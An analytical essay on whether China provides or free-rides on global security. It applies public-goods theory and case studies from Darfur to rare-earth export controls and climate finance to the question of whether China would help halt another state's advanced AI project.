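# China's record as provider or free rider of global security, and what it implies for stopping another state's AI project

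## What would make a state a provider or a free rider of global security?

A free rider is a state that enjoys a benefit such as safe shipping and leaves others to provide it, although it could contribute. A provider spends money or effort on something that also benefits other states. American officials and analysts have argued for about twenty years over whether China is a provider or a free rider. China has the world's second-largest economy and a permanent seat, with a veto, on the United Nations Security Council. It depends on seaborne trade, so it benefits from a great deal of order that it did not build. It also holds that no state may intervene in another's internal affairs, which is hard to reconcile with most ways of making a dangerous government stop what it is doing.

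Some strategists now propose that great powers should be ready to halt another state's effort to build the most capable AI systems, by sabotage or force if persuasion fails. Some state would have to fund that and absorb the retaliation. Any forecast of whether China would do so has to start from what makes a state provide security that it cannot keep to itself.

### Why states underpay

Safe sea lanes are the textbook example of a public good, a benefit that nobody can easily keep from others and that one person can use without leaving less for the next. If a navy clears pirates from a strait, the next tanker through is safer whether or not its home country sent a ship, and its passage does not make the strait less safe for the tanker behind it. Analysts at Brookings (2022) count freedom of navigation among four pillars of the global order and describe it as the foundation of the free flow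 of trade and energy.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) is the classic account of who pays for shared security. It seeks to explain why the United States carried so much of the cost of NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser thought self-interest was enough to explain this, while some observers credited American moral superiority.

They argue that a state keeps adding ships or divisions until one more unit is worth no more to it than the unit costs. If b is the value a state puts on one more unit and c is the cost, each state stops at b = c. But every ally benefits from the extra unit too, so the group as a whole should keep adding units until b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c, which would give it more defence. No state goes that far, because none counts the benefit to its allies. The result is too little defence, even when every member is sensible and wants more of it.

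Olson and Zeckhauser then use two invented countries to show who pays for the defence that gets built. Big Atlantis would buy a large force if it stood alone, and Little Atlantis a small one. Once they ally, each benefits from both forces, so each has more defence than it would pay for at the margin. Big Atlantis cuts its force until the total is back to what it wanted alone. That total is already more than Little Atlantis would ever have bought, so Little Atlantis stops paying altogether. If the model allows for free protection making a country richer, both may contribute, but the larger one's share of the cost still exceeds its share of the benefits. "Larger" here means the state that puts the higher absolute value on the good. That is usually the bigger economy, though a frontier with the enemy can have the same effect. Zeckhauser (2015) later wrote that, other things equal, a player twice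 as big benefits twice as much from each unit.

Olson and Zeckhauser's evidence that larger allies spend a larger share of their income on defence was decent but thin. Among fourteen NATO members in 1964, the United States, with a national product of $569 billion, spent 9.0% on defence, while Luxembourg, with about half a billion, spent 1.7%. The rank correlation between size and share spent was 0.49, which is significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test. Portugal was a large exception, with the second-smallest economy on the list and the second-highest defence share, at 7.7%. They cite its troops fighting the independence movement in Angola as an example of forces that serve a purely national purpose and strengthen an alliance by accident. States often pay for public goods because they get a private benefit at the same time.

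The economic historian Charles Kindleberger drew a starker conclusion about the world economy: in a world of small and medium-sized countries, everybody hopes that somebody else will keep the system stable, so nobody does. *Hegemonic Stability Theory*, an assessment of the idea that order depends on a dominant state, quotes his verdict that there has to be "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Kindleberger was writing about economic stability, so applying his argument to security is an analogy. His insistence on exactly one provider also looks too strong, since two states can both contribute in the softer version of the Atlantis model. But his point that an arrangement needs somebody to underwrite it, meaning to accept its lasting costs and risks beyond voting for it, does carry over to security. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Can China Become a Defender of Free Trade?* recounts how the American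 political scientist Joseph Nye applied this worry to China in January 2017, warning that a China too weak to supply global public goods could be as dangerous as one strong enough to fight the United States.

China doesn't fully fit the Atlantis story, because Little Atlantis trusts Big Atlantis, while China depends on sea lanes that a rival's navy patrols and could close to Chinese ships in a war. Safe passage is therefore a public good for China in peacetime, but Washington could withhold it in a crisis. This gives Beijing a private reason to own a navy, whatever it thinks of its duties to the world.

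### A payment rule

A short inequality puts these motives side by side. A state contributes when

Δq × L + S > C + R + D

Here Δq is how much the state's own effort lowers the probability of the danger, L is what the state would lose if the danger came true, and S is any side gain, such as prestige or practice for its navy. The state weighs these against C, the money and lives it spends directly; R, the retaliation it expects; and D, the harm from a precedent that others may later use against it. Olson and Zeckhauser's model has counterparts for everything except R and D, because an ally who buys more tanks does not usually provoke the other allies or give them a legal argument, whereas a state that forces another to stop something does provoke it and give it such an argument.

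A trading state might depend on a strait that an armed group threatens to close. All the numbers in this example are invented. The state would lose $100 billion if the strait closed. Sending ships would bring it a side gain of $1 billion, but would cost $6 billion directly, $3 billion in expected retaliation and $2 billion in precedent. Without any patrol, the chance of closure is 50%. The state's ships alone would cut that to 20%. If a friendly navy is going to act anyway, the chance falls to 5%, and adding the state's ships would only cut it to 3%.

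| Invented figures | Another navy will act | Nobody else will act |
|---|---|---|
| Δq | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Δq × L | 2 | 30 |
| Δq × L + S | 3 | 31 |
| C + R + D | 11 | 11 |
| Decision | Stays home | Sends ships |

The same state, with the same interests and navy, free rides in one column and provides in the other. It breaks even at a Δq of 0.10, so its choice depends on whether it believes its own effort would shift the odds by more than ten percentage points.

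Suppose instead that Δq is 0.05 and that ten states would each lose 100. A state deciding whether to send a patrol weighs 5 + 1 against 11 and stays home, although the patrol would have prevented an expected loss of 50 across all ten. This is the underpayment problem again. Or suppose instead that the armed group is a government with nuclear weapons, and R rises from 3 to 40. The right-hand side is now 48, and the state stays home even when nobody else will act. It would be odd to call that free riding, since the state is held back by fear and has no one else's effort to rely on.

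If two capable states face the same danger and each believes the other will act, each sees a small Δq, so under the rule neither acts. Each also has a reason to look unwilling, because other states can wait if they know it will step in at the last moment. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed the same problem in alliances, where a large member's threat to stop paying is hard to believe because that member would suffer most from carrying it out.

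The letters stand for beliefs inside a government, which outsiders can't measure. So the rule helps sort out the reasons a state gives for its choices, but it is poorly suited to predicting those choices precisely.

### Invest, hold up or accept

The payment rule treats a state as either contributing or not, but a state that others need can gain more by demanding something in return for its help. *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (Kastner, Pearson and Rector, 2016) builds a theory of China's behaviour around this option and tests it on North Korea's nuclear programme and the regulation of international finance. The theory aims to explain why China sometimes helps to build international regimes (standing sets of rules and institutions) and at other times leaves the work to others or obstructs it. It looks at China's bargaining position on each issue, whereas earlier accounts pointed to China's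 inherent disposition or its gradual education in international norms.

In this theory, China's choice depends first on its outside options, meaning how well it would do if the common arrangement failed, compared with how the established powers would do. When those options are poor, China invests in the arrangement. When they are good, its choice depends on whether the others regard it as indispensable. If they do, China threatens to withhold support until it wins concessions, which the theory calls hold-up. If they don't, it free rides on what they provide.

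In the payment rule, a state with good outside options has a smaller L, and an indispensable state has a large Δq. A state can then use hold-up to make the other side raise S.

In *China's Strategic Multilateralism*, Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2018) extend their test to four areas, using the theory's labels to classify China's behavior. On security in Central Asia, China moved from accepting to investing. In global finance it went from accepting to hold-up, and in climate negotiations from hold-up to investing. On nuclear proliferation it mostly accepted, while investing selectively on North Korea. China's behavior varied this much under one ruling party, which counts against any view that it is, or is not, a free rider by nature.

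The book also distinguishes complying with a regime from what Kastner and colleagues call second-order cooperation, the more demanding work of building the regime and getting others to comply. A state can comply fully and still leave enforcement to others. Enforcement is what matters most for stopping another country's weapons or AI project.

The theory's weakness is that it is easier to tell whether China had "good outside options" or was "indispensable" once one knows what it did. Its proponents claim only that these factors matter, other things being equal. Other explanations fit some of the same facts. *A Plum for a Peach?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review* that draws on Chinese-language sources and interviews with former American and South Korean officials, ties China's help on North Korea to how far Washington has reassured Beijing about Taiwan. If so, the concession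 China wants is an ongoing one, on a matter with no direct link to North Korea's warheads.

### From "responsible stakeholder" to "free rider"

The American complaint began as an invitation on 21 September 2005, when Robert Zoellick, then Deputy Secretary of State, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that China should become a "responsible stakeholder". In the speech, *Whither China* (Zoellick, 2005), he argued, without using the words "free rider", that China had a responsibility to strengthen the system that had enabled its success. He called North Korea the "most pressing opportunity", said Iran would reveal how serious China was about non-proliferation, and said that in Sudan China "should take more than oil".

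His central claim was that responsible stakeholders see that the international system sustains their prosperity, "so they work to sustain that system". Olson and Zeckhauser's argument implies that this conclusion does not follow, because a state can benefit enormously from a system and still have no reason to contribute to it as long as somebody else will.

The phrase was well received in China. Interpreters struggled to find a Chinese word for "stakeholder", but policy circles in both countries soon adopted the term, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Robert Zoellick's Responsible Stakeholder Speech*. A commentator in the state-owned China Daily praised the speech as proof that President Bush rejected containment. Zoellick was still talking about China "sustaining and building that system from which it benefits a great deal" when he visited Beijing in January 2006,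 according to USA Today's *US sees broad, responsible role for China* (2006).

The tone had soured by November 2009, when Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, published an opinion piece titled *Beijing, Global Free-Rider* days before Barack Obama's first visit to China as president. The piece credits China for its anti-piracy ships off Somalia and its UN peacekeepers, then explains why China would do little more. On North Korea, Beijing feared a collapse that would send refugees over the border and perhaps bring American troops closer. It did not see Iran as an urgent threat, and it needed Iran for energy. It saw Afghanistan as "NATO's war" and thought it unwinnable, and joining in risked a backlash in the largely Muslim region of Xinjiang and attacks by transnational terrorists.

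Only some of this is free riding. A free rider wants a result and leaves the burden of achieving it to others. If China did not much fear an Iranian bomb, its L was small, and it was declining to contribute to something that Washington wanted more than it did. The term fits North Korea even less, because China was protecting a stable buffer it valued from sanctions that Washington thought would make everyone safer. The term fits best where China plainly wanted the outcome, as with a secure and stable Afghanistan, which Kleine-Ahlbrandt says it also hoped for.

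In August 2014, Obama said that China had been a free rider for thirty years. He was talking about Iraq, where American aircraft were bombing the Islamic State while China bought the oil. *China Is No International Security Free Rider*, a reply in the Asia-Pacific magazine The Diplomat, defended China with several arguments of uneven quality. It pointed out that Chinese investment in Iraqi roads and communications helped to stabilise the country, which is fair, though the investors also expected to profit. It also blamed the 2003 invasion for Iraq's troubles and concluded that whoever caused them should fix them. That may be just, but it has no bearing on who was benefiting from the effort to fix them.

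The reply's better arguments concern power. One is that the United States was itself a free rider in the nineteenth century, when its navy was weak. Another is that leaders put up with free riders because leadership brings dominance and prestige. Washington would almost certainly not have welcomed Chinese troops in Iraq. The incumbent provider gets an S of its own and does not want to share it, so some of China's absence from hard security work suited both governments. The reply still conceded that China would go on "free riding" for some years, until it had built the capacity to do otherwise.

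Chinese scholars had already been pressing China to contribute more. In 2012 Wang Yizhou of Peking University argued that it had to make contributions comparable to Britain's and America's to stop looking like a "lame colossus", according to *Can China Offer the World "Public Goods"?* (The National Interest, 2016). Xi Jinping dropped Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile after becoming president in 2013, and *China and International Public Goods (I)* (Wu and Lye, 2016) describes a deliberate turn towards providing such goods. These discussions use the term "public goods" loosely. The National Interest's main example is the navy's hospital ship, *Peace Ark*, which treated 30,086 cases on its 2013 round of port calls and 2,208 after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines that year. A cataract operation in a foreign port is generous, but it is a private good because only the patient receives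 it.

### Four tests

So a contribution needs closer inspection than the word "provider" gives it, and four questions do most of the work.

A pledge, a commercial loan and a grant can have the same headline figure, but only money the state does not get back, or risk it is not compensated for, counts fully as a cost.

Whether a state provides global security depends partly on who else benefits from its actions. A Chinese naval escort provides security to others if it protects any merchant ship that joins, rather than only Chinese ones, even if the navy also benefits from the practice.

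The risk of retaliation (R) depends partly on whether the target consents. Peacekeepers who arrive with the host government's agreement face some danger, but that government has no cause to retaliate against the state that sent them. Sanctions, sabotage and bombing are coercive restraint, which makes a state stop a programme against its will, and in those cases R can outweigh everything else. A long record of providing help that recipients wanted is therefore weak evidence about a state's readiness to coerce.

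Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can block it. The Council's approval matters to any state that wants legal cover. It matters more to China, because if the precedent is that such action needs Council approval, China can veto any attempt to apply it to China. A precedent that a few states set on their own authority offers no such protection, so D is higher for a government that worries about foreign interference over Taiwan.

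## What does China's doctrine of non-interference forbid, and when has Beijing set it aside?

### A principle that began in Tibet

China's rule that no state may meddle in another's internal affairs dates from a negotiation over Tibet. After establishing relations with Communist China in 1950, India hoped to keep the special privileges that Britain had extracted there from the Qing dynasty, but Beijing wanted to end them. When talks opened on 31 December 1953, Premier Zhou Enlai offered the Indian delegation five principles to guide them, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Initiation of the Five Principles of Peaceful Co-Existence*. Both governments put the principles into the preamble of the treaty they signed on 29 April 1954, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the People's Republic of China and the Republic of India* (1954). They are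 respect for each other's territorial integrity and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The treaty refers to the "Tibet Region of China", so India accepted in writing that Tibet was China's internal affair. The treaty lapsed in 1962, a few months before the two countries fought a border war.

So the principle protected Chinese territory first. It also appealed to governments that had just escaped colonial rule, and Xi Jinping drew on that history when he marked its seventieth anniversary. Xi (2024), in *Carrying Forward the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*, called non-interference a "golden rule" just after asking countries to respect each other's "core interests and major concerns". Core interests are the matters on which Beijing will not compromise, above all Communist Party rule, sovereignty and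 Taiwan. The two requests can conflict when another country's internal decision affects one of China's core interests.

Chinese officials present the doctrine as a plain reading of the UN Charter. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, and the Charter's first stated purpose includes collective action against threats to peace. Beijing emphasizes sovereign equality, which the State Council Information Office's June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, calls "the supreme norm regulating state-to-state relations". Even on this reading, outsiders may compel a government if the Security Council orders it.

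Xi repackaged the doctrine in April 2022 as the Global Security Initiative, and the Foreign Ministry followed with a concept paper in February 2023. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (2023) judged, rightly it seems, that the paper mostly restates old principles while claiming a much larger role for China in world politics. The text, reproduced in iGCU's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), includes the line "War and sanctions are no fundamental solution to disputes". It also includes a call for states to take seriously the "legitimate security concerns of all countries", which is in tension with non-interference. Under non-interference, a radar on a neighbour's soil is that neighbour's own affair, but China could object to it as a security concern.

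### What the doctrine rules out

In practice the doctrine comes down to three working rules, on host consent, Security Council approval, and unilateral sanctions and regime change.

Host consent means that foreign forces operate in a country only if its government agrees. The concept paper endorses the UN's peacekeeping principles of consent, impartiality and no use of force except in self-defence or defence of the mandate. Those principles are a large part of why China is comfortable sending peacekeepers. China similarly expects mediators to act according to the needs and wishes of the countries concerned.

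The clearest recent text on Security Council approval is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), which the two countries signed in Moscow on 8 May 2025. It condemns military interventions that rest neither on self-defence nor on a Chapter VII resolution. The ministry's *The Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2016) had condemned "unilateral military interventions" without spelling out either exception. The new wording may only be clearer drafting, since the Charter has always allowed self-defence, but Russia invaded Ukraine between the two declarations and called it self-defence. A commentator at Lawfare had already suspected that the 2016 text served partly to justify Chinese and Russian conduct in the South China Sea and Ukraine.

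The rule against unilateral sanctions covers economic penalties that a state imposes without a Council decision. Both declarations warn that states can defeat the purpose of the Council's measures by adding their own penalties, and both condemn interference aimed at changing a legitimate government. The June 2026 white paper also accuses some countries of stretching the idea of national security to hold back the economic and technological progress of others.

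The doctrine has loopholes. The 2025 declaration condemns unilateral sanctions "that violate international law", so a government can argue that its own penalties are lawful. The doctrine also doesn't forbid private persuasion, so a powerful customer can put considerable pressure on a weak supplier without breaking it.

### Leaning on Khartoum

China set non-interference aside in Sudan. By early 2007, at least 200,000 people had died in the western region of Darfur and more than two million civilians had fled their homes, according to a Human Rights Watch (2007) letter to President Hu Jintao. Sudan's government was backing the militias responsible for much of the killing. China bought two-thirds of Sudan's oil and was the country's largest investor, according to Sudan Tribune's *China tells Sudan to give UN bigger role in Darfur resolution* (2007). China abstained when the Security Council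 voted in August 2006 to send UN troops to Darfur. The resolution invited the Sudanese government's consent, but the government refused.

Beijing then began to press Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, which was unusual for it. International Crisis Group (2007) dates the first signs of quiet pressure to mid-2006. In February 2007 Hu told Bashir in person that the UN should have a bigger role. In March China's UN ambassador openly expressed frustration that Bashir had gone back on his word about a joint UN and African Union force. In May Beijing appointed a special envoy, Liu Guijin, and offered 275 engineers for the force. Liu said in June that China had used "very direct language" in private while avoiding public criticism, according to China Daily's *China advises peacekeeping for Darfur* (2007). Sudan agreed to the force that month, and on 31 July the Council authorised 26,000 personnel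 (United Nations press record), with China voting in favour.

Accounts from Crisis Group and Human Rights Watch are good evidence that China pushed Sudan to accept peacekeepers, but they don't establish that this pressure changed Khartoum's mind. Human Rights Watch is credible on this point because it was pressing Beijing to do more and still credited it, in January 2007, with positive steps to encourage Sudan to accept a UN force. Liu claimed that Sudan's consent "could not be separated" from Chinese efforts, as Daniel Schearf reported for Voice of America, but this is weaker evidence because he was the envoy and was judging his own work. China's pressure plainly had limits, since Sudan had renewed its refusal to let the peacekeepers in that May, right after talks with Liu, according to the Sudan Tribune.

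China's motive is also disputed. Beijing was about to host the 2008 Olympics, and Liu's appointment came shortly after 100 American lawmakers wrote to Hu demanding action. Crisis Group argues that China had begun to move well before the criticism became intense, which fits its mid-2006 date. Both explanations are probably true, with the Games making an existing effort more public. The Los Angeles Times' *Olympics near, China bends on Darfur issue* reported that by March 2008 Liu was telling foreign reporters that China was using its relationship with Khartoum "to exert leverage".

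Beijing would not attach a penalty to its pressure on Sudan. A critic writing for the Carnegie Council complained that China voted for the July resolution only after weakening its mandate and insisting on no threat of sanctions, even if Sudan failed to comply. In Sudan Tribune's *China urges support to Darfur peacekeeping force*, Liu said that "Pressure cannot solve anything", although he was applying pressure himself. He seems to have distinguished between pressure that Khartoum could refuse without a stated penalty and pressure backed by one. China set aside its habit of keeping quiet about a friend's conduct, but it kept the rules on consent and sanctions.

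### Libya, and what Beijing learned from it

China went further in 2011, when it joined a unanimous vote for Resolution 1970 on 26 February as Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters. The resolution imposed an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes on Libya's rulers and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. China had abstained when the Council referred Darfur to the same court in 2005. It also had citizens in danger in Libya at the time. It was evacuating some 36,000 of them over ten days, its first such evacuation with military help, according to the Government of Canada's *The role of the Chinese military beyond its 'near abroad'*.

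On 17 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya and set up a no-fly zone. Ten members voted for it, and China, Russia, Brazil, Germany and India abstained. A Chinese veto would have blocked it. China's ambassador said that his government had serious difficulties with parts of the text but gave weight to the wishes of the Arab League, which had asked for a no-fly zone five days before. Gaddafi had not consented, but China came close to treating the request from Libya's neighbours as a substitute for his consent.

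The air campaign lasted seven months. Rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October. Officials in Beijing and Moscow concluded that Western governments had used a mandate to protect civilians to overthrow a regime. China had helped to create a precedent without controlling how others used it, and had discovered how large D, the harm from a precedent in the payment rule, could be.

The standard account is that this lesson led China to veto resolutions on Syria. On 4 October 2011 China and Russia blocked a resolution that condemned Bashar al-Assad's crackdown and raised the possibility of sanctions. By July 2020 China had cast ten vetoes on Syria, all alongside Russia. These blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court in 2014 and sanctions over chemical weapons in 2017. Several later vetoes concerned the routes by which aid crossed Syria's borders, not regime change.

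I think Libya only partly explains China's vetoes on Syria, because China had vetoed similar resolutions before Libya. With Russia, it blocked a resolution on Myanmar in January 2007 and sanctions on Zimbabwe in July 2008. Its vetoes on Syria were a return to its usual practice after an exception for Libya. Russia's lead also mattered, and China never vetoed a Syria resolution alone. Russia had a naval base in Syria and much closer ties to Assad, and it vetoed several drafts on which China abstained, including one in April 2017 after a nerve agent attack at Khan Sheikhoun.

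The one large exception came in September 2013, when China voted for Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up its chemical weapons and threatened Chapter VII measures if it did not. By then, Assad had already agreed to disarm under threat of American air strikes.

### The argument inside China

Wang Yizhou, the Peking University scholar who worried about China looking like a "lame colossus", made the best-known case for loosening non-interference in his 2011 book on "creative involvement". He argued that China's interests abroad had outgrown a policy of keeping a low profile. He wanted China to mediate, propose solutions and supply public goods, choosing its cases and preferring methods that the local parties and the UN would regard as legitimate. Wang did not want to abandon non-interference, and he contrasted his idea with Western intervention. China's diplomacy over Darfur fits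 his approach well.

In 2012 Ruan Zongze, of the Foreign Ministry's think-tank, offered a more guarded response to Libya, which he called "responsible protection". It was a Chinese version of the "responsibility to protect", the principle endorsed at the 2005 World Summit that sovereignty does not entitle a state to commit mass atrocities. Ruan accepted that outsiders might sometimes protect civilians, but he argued that only the Security Council could authorise force, that diplomacy had to fail first, that the aim could not be to topple a government, and that the states that intervened had to help rebuild afterwards.

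Defenders of the orthodox view reply that any loosening will hurt China. If Beijing judges how Sudan treats Darfur, others will judge how China treats Xinjiang and Tibet. Non-interference also wins China friends among governments tired of Western lectures. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *China and Global Crises* describes Chinese writers who suspected Washington of plotting to draw China into the "vortex" of Iraq and the Middle East. Official language has stayed with the orthodox view, as Xi's "golden rule" shows.

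The two camps differ less than they appear to. Wang's kind of involvement depends on someone local welcoming it, and Ruan's depends on the Security Council, where China has a veto. Neither offers a way to make an unwilling government stop something when the Council is deadlocked.

### How China coerces on its own account

China does have ways to hurt an unwilling government, and it uses them without asking the Council.

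In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, to protect against North Korean attack. Beijing objected that the system's radar could look into China and weaken its nuclear deterrent. After the South Korean conglomerate Lotte gave up a golf course for the site, Chinese inspectors closed most of its supermarkets in China, citing fire safety. Travel agencies stopped selling group tours, and Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from about 8 million in 2016 to just over 4 million in 2017. The two governments agreed to repair relations that October, after Seoul said it was not considering more THAAD batteries, membership of an American missile defence network, or a three-way alliance with Washington and Tokyo. The battery stayed in place, and Lotte sold its supermarkets in China.

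China punished Lithuania for letting Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in November 2021 under the name "Taiwanese" instead of "Taipei", the name most countries insist on. Beijing had already recalled its ambassador, and it now downgraded relations. In December Lithuanian exporters found that their country was no longer listed in China's customs system. European firms reported pressure to drop Lithuanian parts from their products. Lithuania's exports to China fell by about 80% in the first ten months of 2022. But China had taken only around 1% of its exports, so Lithuania could withstand the pressure, and the office kept its name. The European Union opened a case at the World Trade Organization in January 2022, suspended it two years later and let it lapse.

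Beijing never announced the trade penalties in either case, although it did openly sanction a Lithuanian deputy minister in August 2022 for visiting Taiwan. It blamed safety inspectors or public anger for the lost trade, or denied that anything was going on. These denials made the penalties less of a precedent, because Beijing could keep condemning other countries' trade sanctions without admitting to its own.

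That changed with minerals. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These metals go into cars, turbines and missile guidance. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely read as retaliation for American limits on chip technology. In April 2025, after President Trump announced his global tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. On 9 October 2025 it required companies in third countries to get Chinese permission before exporting goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

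In the Moscow declaration five months earlier, China had condemned states that apply their national law beyond their borders in breach of international law. But it now wanted a say over sales from a factory in a third country to a customer in a fourth, an approach copied from Washington, which has long done much the same with chips.

Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on critical software exports. After he met Xi in Busan at the end of October, China suspended its October rare-earth export rules for a year. In return, Washington reportedly delayed a rule that would have extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). China's April licensing requirement for seven rare-earth elements stayed in force, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

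In November 2026 Beijing extended the pause on the October rules by two months, to 10 January 2027, and the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes that general licensing and a ban on exports to American military users remain. Short renewals let Beijing threaten to reimpose the restrictions at each round of trade talks.

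Japan is the newest target of Chinese pressure. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for its forces to fight alongside an ally. Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* (2026) describes China's response. China demanded a retraction, and within two weeks it had warned its citizens against travel to Japan and told Tokyo that its seafood paperwork was inadequate. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military applications, to Japanese military users. In February it cut off 20 Japanese entities from such goods and put another 20 under closer scrutiny. Chinese customs recorded no shipments of gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium to Japan in June.

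China's pressure on Japan has done real damage but achieved little politically. In October 2026 arrivals from mainland China were down 47% on a year earlier, at 379,500, according to The Rio Times' *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (2026). Takaichi said in January that her words did not mean Japan would automatically fight, but she has not withdrawn them. She and Xi shook hands in Shenzhen in November but held no talks. Japan's government plans to ease the shortages by using state stockpiles and finding other mineral suppliers, as the news agency Jiji reported in *Japan Biz Community Working to Ease Tokyo-Beijing Tensions*. China still depends on Japanese chip-making equipment but is looking for alternatives, according to *Japan, China Shifting to Selective Economic Dependence* (2026).

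### Where the line runs

Beijing distinguishes its own coercion from the kind it condemns by calling its measures countermeasures, meaning lawful responses to another state's wrongful act. International law allows countermeasures if they are proportionate, and a 2021 Chinese law against foreign sanctions rests on the idea. The idea gives China a decent argument against American tariffs and chip controls, but a much weaker one against its neighbours. Beijing says that Takaichi's remarks contradicted the spirit of the 1972 accord in which Japan recognised the People's Republic. Still, a prime minister answering questions in her own parliament looks like a clear case of an internal affair, and so does a missile battery on South Korean soil.

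A more cynical answer is that China coerces only over its core interests. The cases allow a rough test.

| Case | What the other government did | Party rule, sovereignty or Taiwan at stake? | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 2006–07 | Abused its own people | No | Private persuasion |
| Libya, February 2011 | Attacked its own people | No | Voted for Council sanctions |
| Syria, 2011–20 | Attacked its own people | No | Ten vetoes |
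| South Korea, 2016–17 | Hosted an American radar | Arguable | Unannounced penalties |
| Lithuania, from 2021 | Upgraded ties with Taiwan | Yes | Mostly unannounced penalties |
| United States, 2024–26 | Imposed chip controls and tariffs | No | Formal export controls |
| Japan, from 2025 | Spoke of fighting over Taiwan | Yes | Formal and informal penalties |

A narrow definition of core interests explains China's pressure on Lithuania and Japan, but not its controls on mineral exports to the United States, which it imposed in response to a trade and technology dispute. A 2011 Chinese white paper listed the conditions for sustained economic development among the country's core interests. That broader definition would cover the mineral controls, but it would also cover almost any dispute, so the theory would no longer predict anything.

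Who suffers the harm explains China's choices better. In all four cases where China acted alone, it was responding to something it regarded as directed at itself. Where a government was harming its own people, China used only persuasion or the UN Security Council. Its votes for UN sanctions on North Korea are a partial exception, because they concern a weapons programme aimed mainly at others, but those sanctions also went through the Council. Seven cases, picked because they are well known, can't prove a rule, but they are strong evidence against the idea that China objects to coercion as such.

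The target's ability to retaliate also seems to matter. In November 2026 Beijing renewed its pause on mineral controls for the United States but kept its curbs on Japan, although both involve some of the same metals. Washington could threaten a 100% tariff and a software ban, while Tokyo has threatened nothing comparable. The comparison is imperfect because Washington made concessions in return and Takaichi has refused the one Beijing wants. Still, the payment rule would predict softer treatment for the country expected to retaliate more.

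All of this is economic pressure. François Godement, introducing the European Council on Foreign Relations study in 2014, thought that China reserved its hard power for its immediate neighbourhood. The Canadian government's paper describes a hypothetical "vigilante" China that enters a country without permission to rescue hostages, or to stop an attack on a pipeline it depends on. Beijing has done neither, but it has warned Japan of a "crushing" military defeat if Tokyo intervenes over Taiwan. In February 1979, after Vietnam overthrew Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government, a Chinese ally, China invaded Vietnam with a large army and pulled out within a month. Beijing called the invasion a counterattack in self-defence, and self-defence is one of the two exceptions that China and Russia spelled out in 2025.

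## What does China pay for climate action in poorer countries?

Climate finance is money that governments give, lend or attract to help poorer countries cut their emissions and cope with a hotter climate. It is the mildest test of China's record because the recipients want the money and no government has to be stopped from doing anything, so R in the payment rule is close to zero. The cost can still hold Beijing back, as can its worry that paying would set a precedent for counting China among the rich countries.

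### A list from 1992

Annex II of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed in 1992, lists the parties that must provide "new and additional financial resources" to developing countries. It names the European Community and two dozen countries, essentially the members of the OECD club of rich economies at the time. China, where income per head was then under $400 a year, is not on the list, and the convention allows changes to the list only with the approval of the country concerned. Turkey was originally included but negotiated its removal in 2002.

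The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the division. Developed countries "shall" provide finance, while the agreement only encourages others to do so voluntarily, so China has no legal duty to pay. Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks public climate funds, notes that the agreement also expects developed countries to take the lead in raising money.

Beijing defends this status with a phrase from the convention, "common but differentiated responsibilities". It means that every country must act, but those that did more to cause the problem and can better afford to fix it must do more. Zhao Yingmin, who led China's delegation at COP29, the 2024 summit in Baku, said that for developed countries climate finance "is not charity, not a gift. It is their duty", S&P Global reported. Asked how large the next global target should be, he said this was up to the countries that make "the mandatory payments",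 though it had to be far more than $100 billion a year.

China's moral case for owing nothing is weaker than its legal one. It now emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, according to *How China's clean-tech machine is transforming the global climate fight*, a Reuters investigation published in Business Standard. Its cumulative emissions since 1850 passed the European Union's in about 2023. Beijing can fairly answer that its cumulative emissions per person are still only about a third of the EU's and that its people are much poorer. These arguments support China paying less than Germany does, but not a rule under which it owes nothing.

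### How much China pays

For years Beijing gave no total. Then Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Baku summit that China had "provided and mobilised" more than 177 billion yuan ($24.5 billion) of project funds for other developing countries since 2016, or a little under $3 billion a year. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that "provided and mobilised" is a phrase rich donors use. Chinese officials had previously spoken only of "South-South cooperation", meaning help between developing countries. It is unclear how Beijing arrived at the figure. "Mobilised" money normally means private investment attracted by public money, so the total may include a good deal that Chinese companies expect to earn back.

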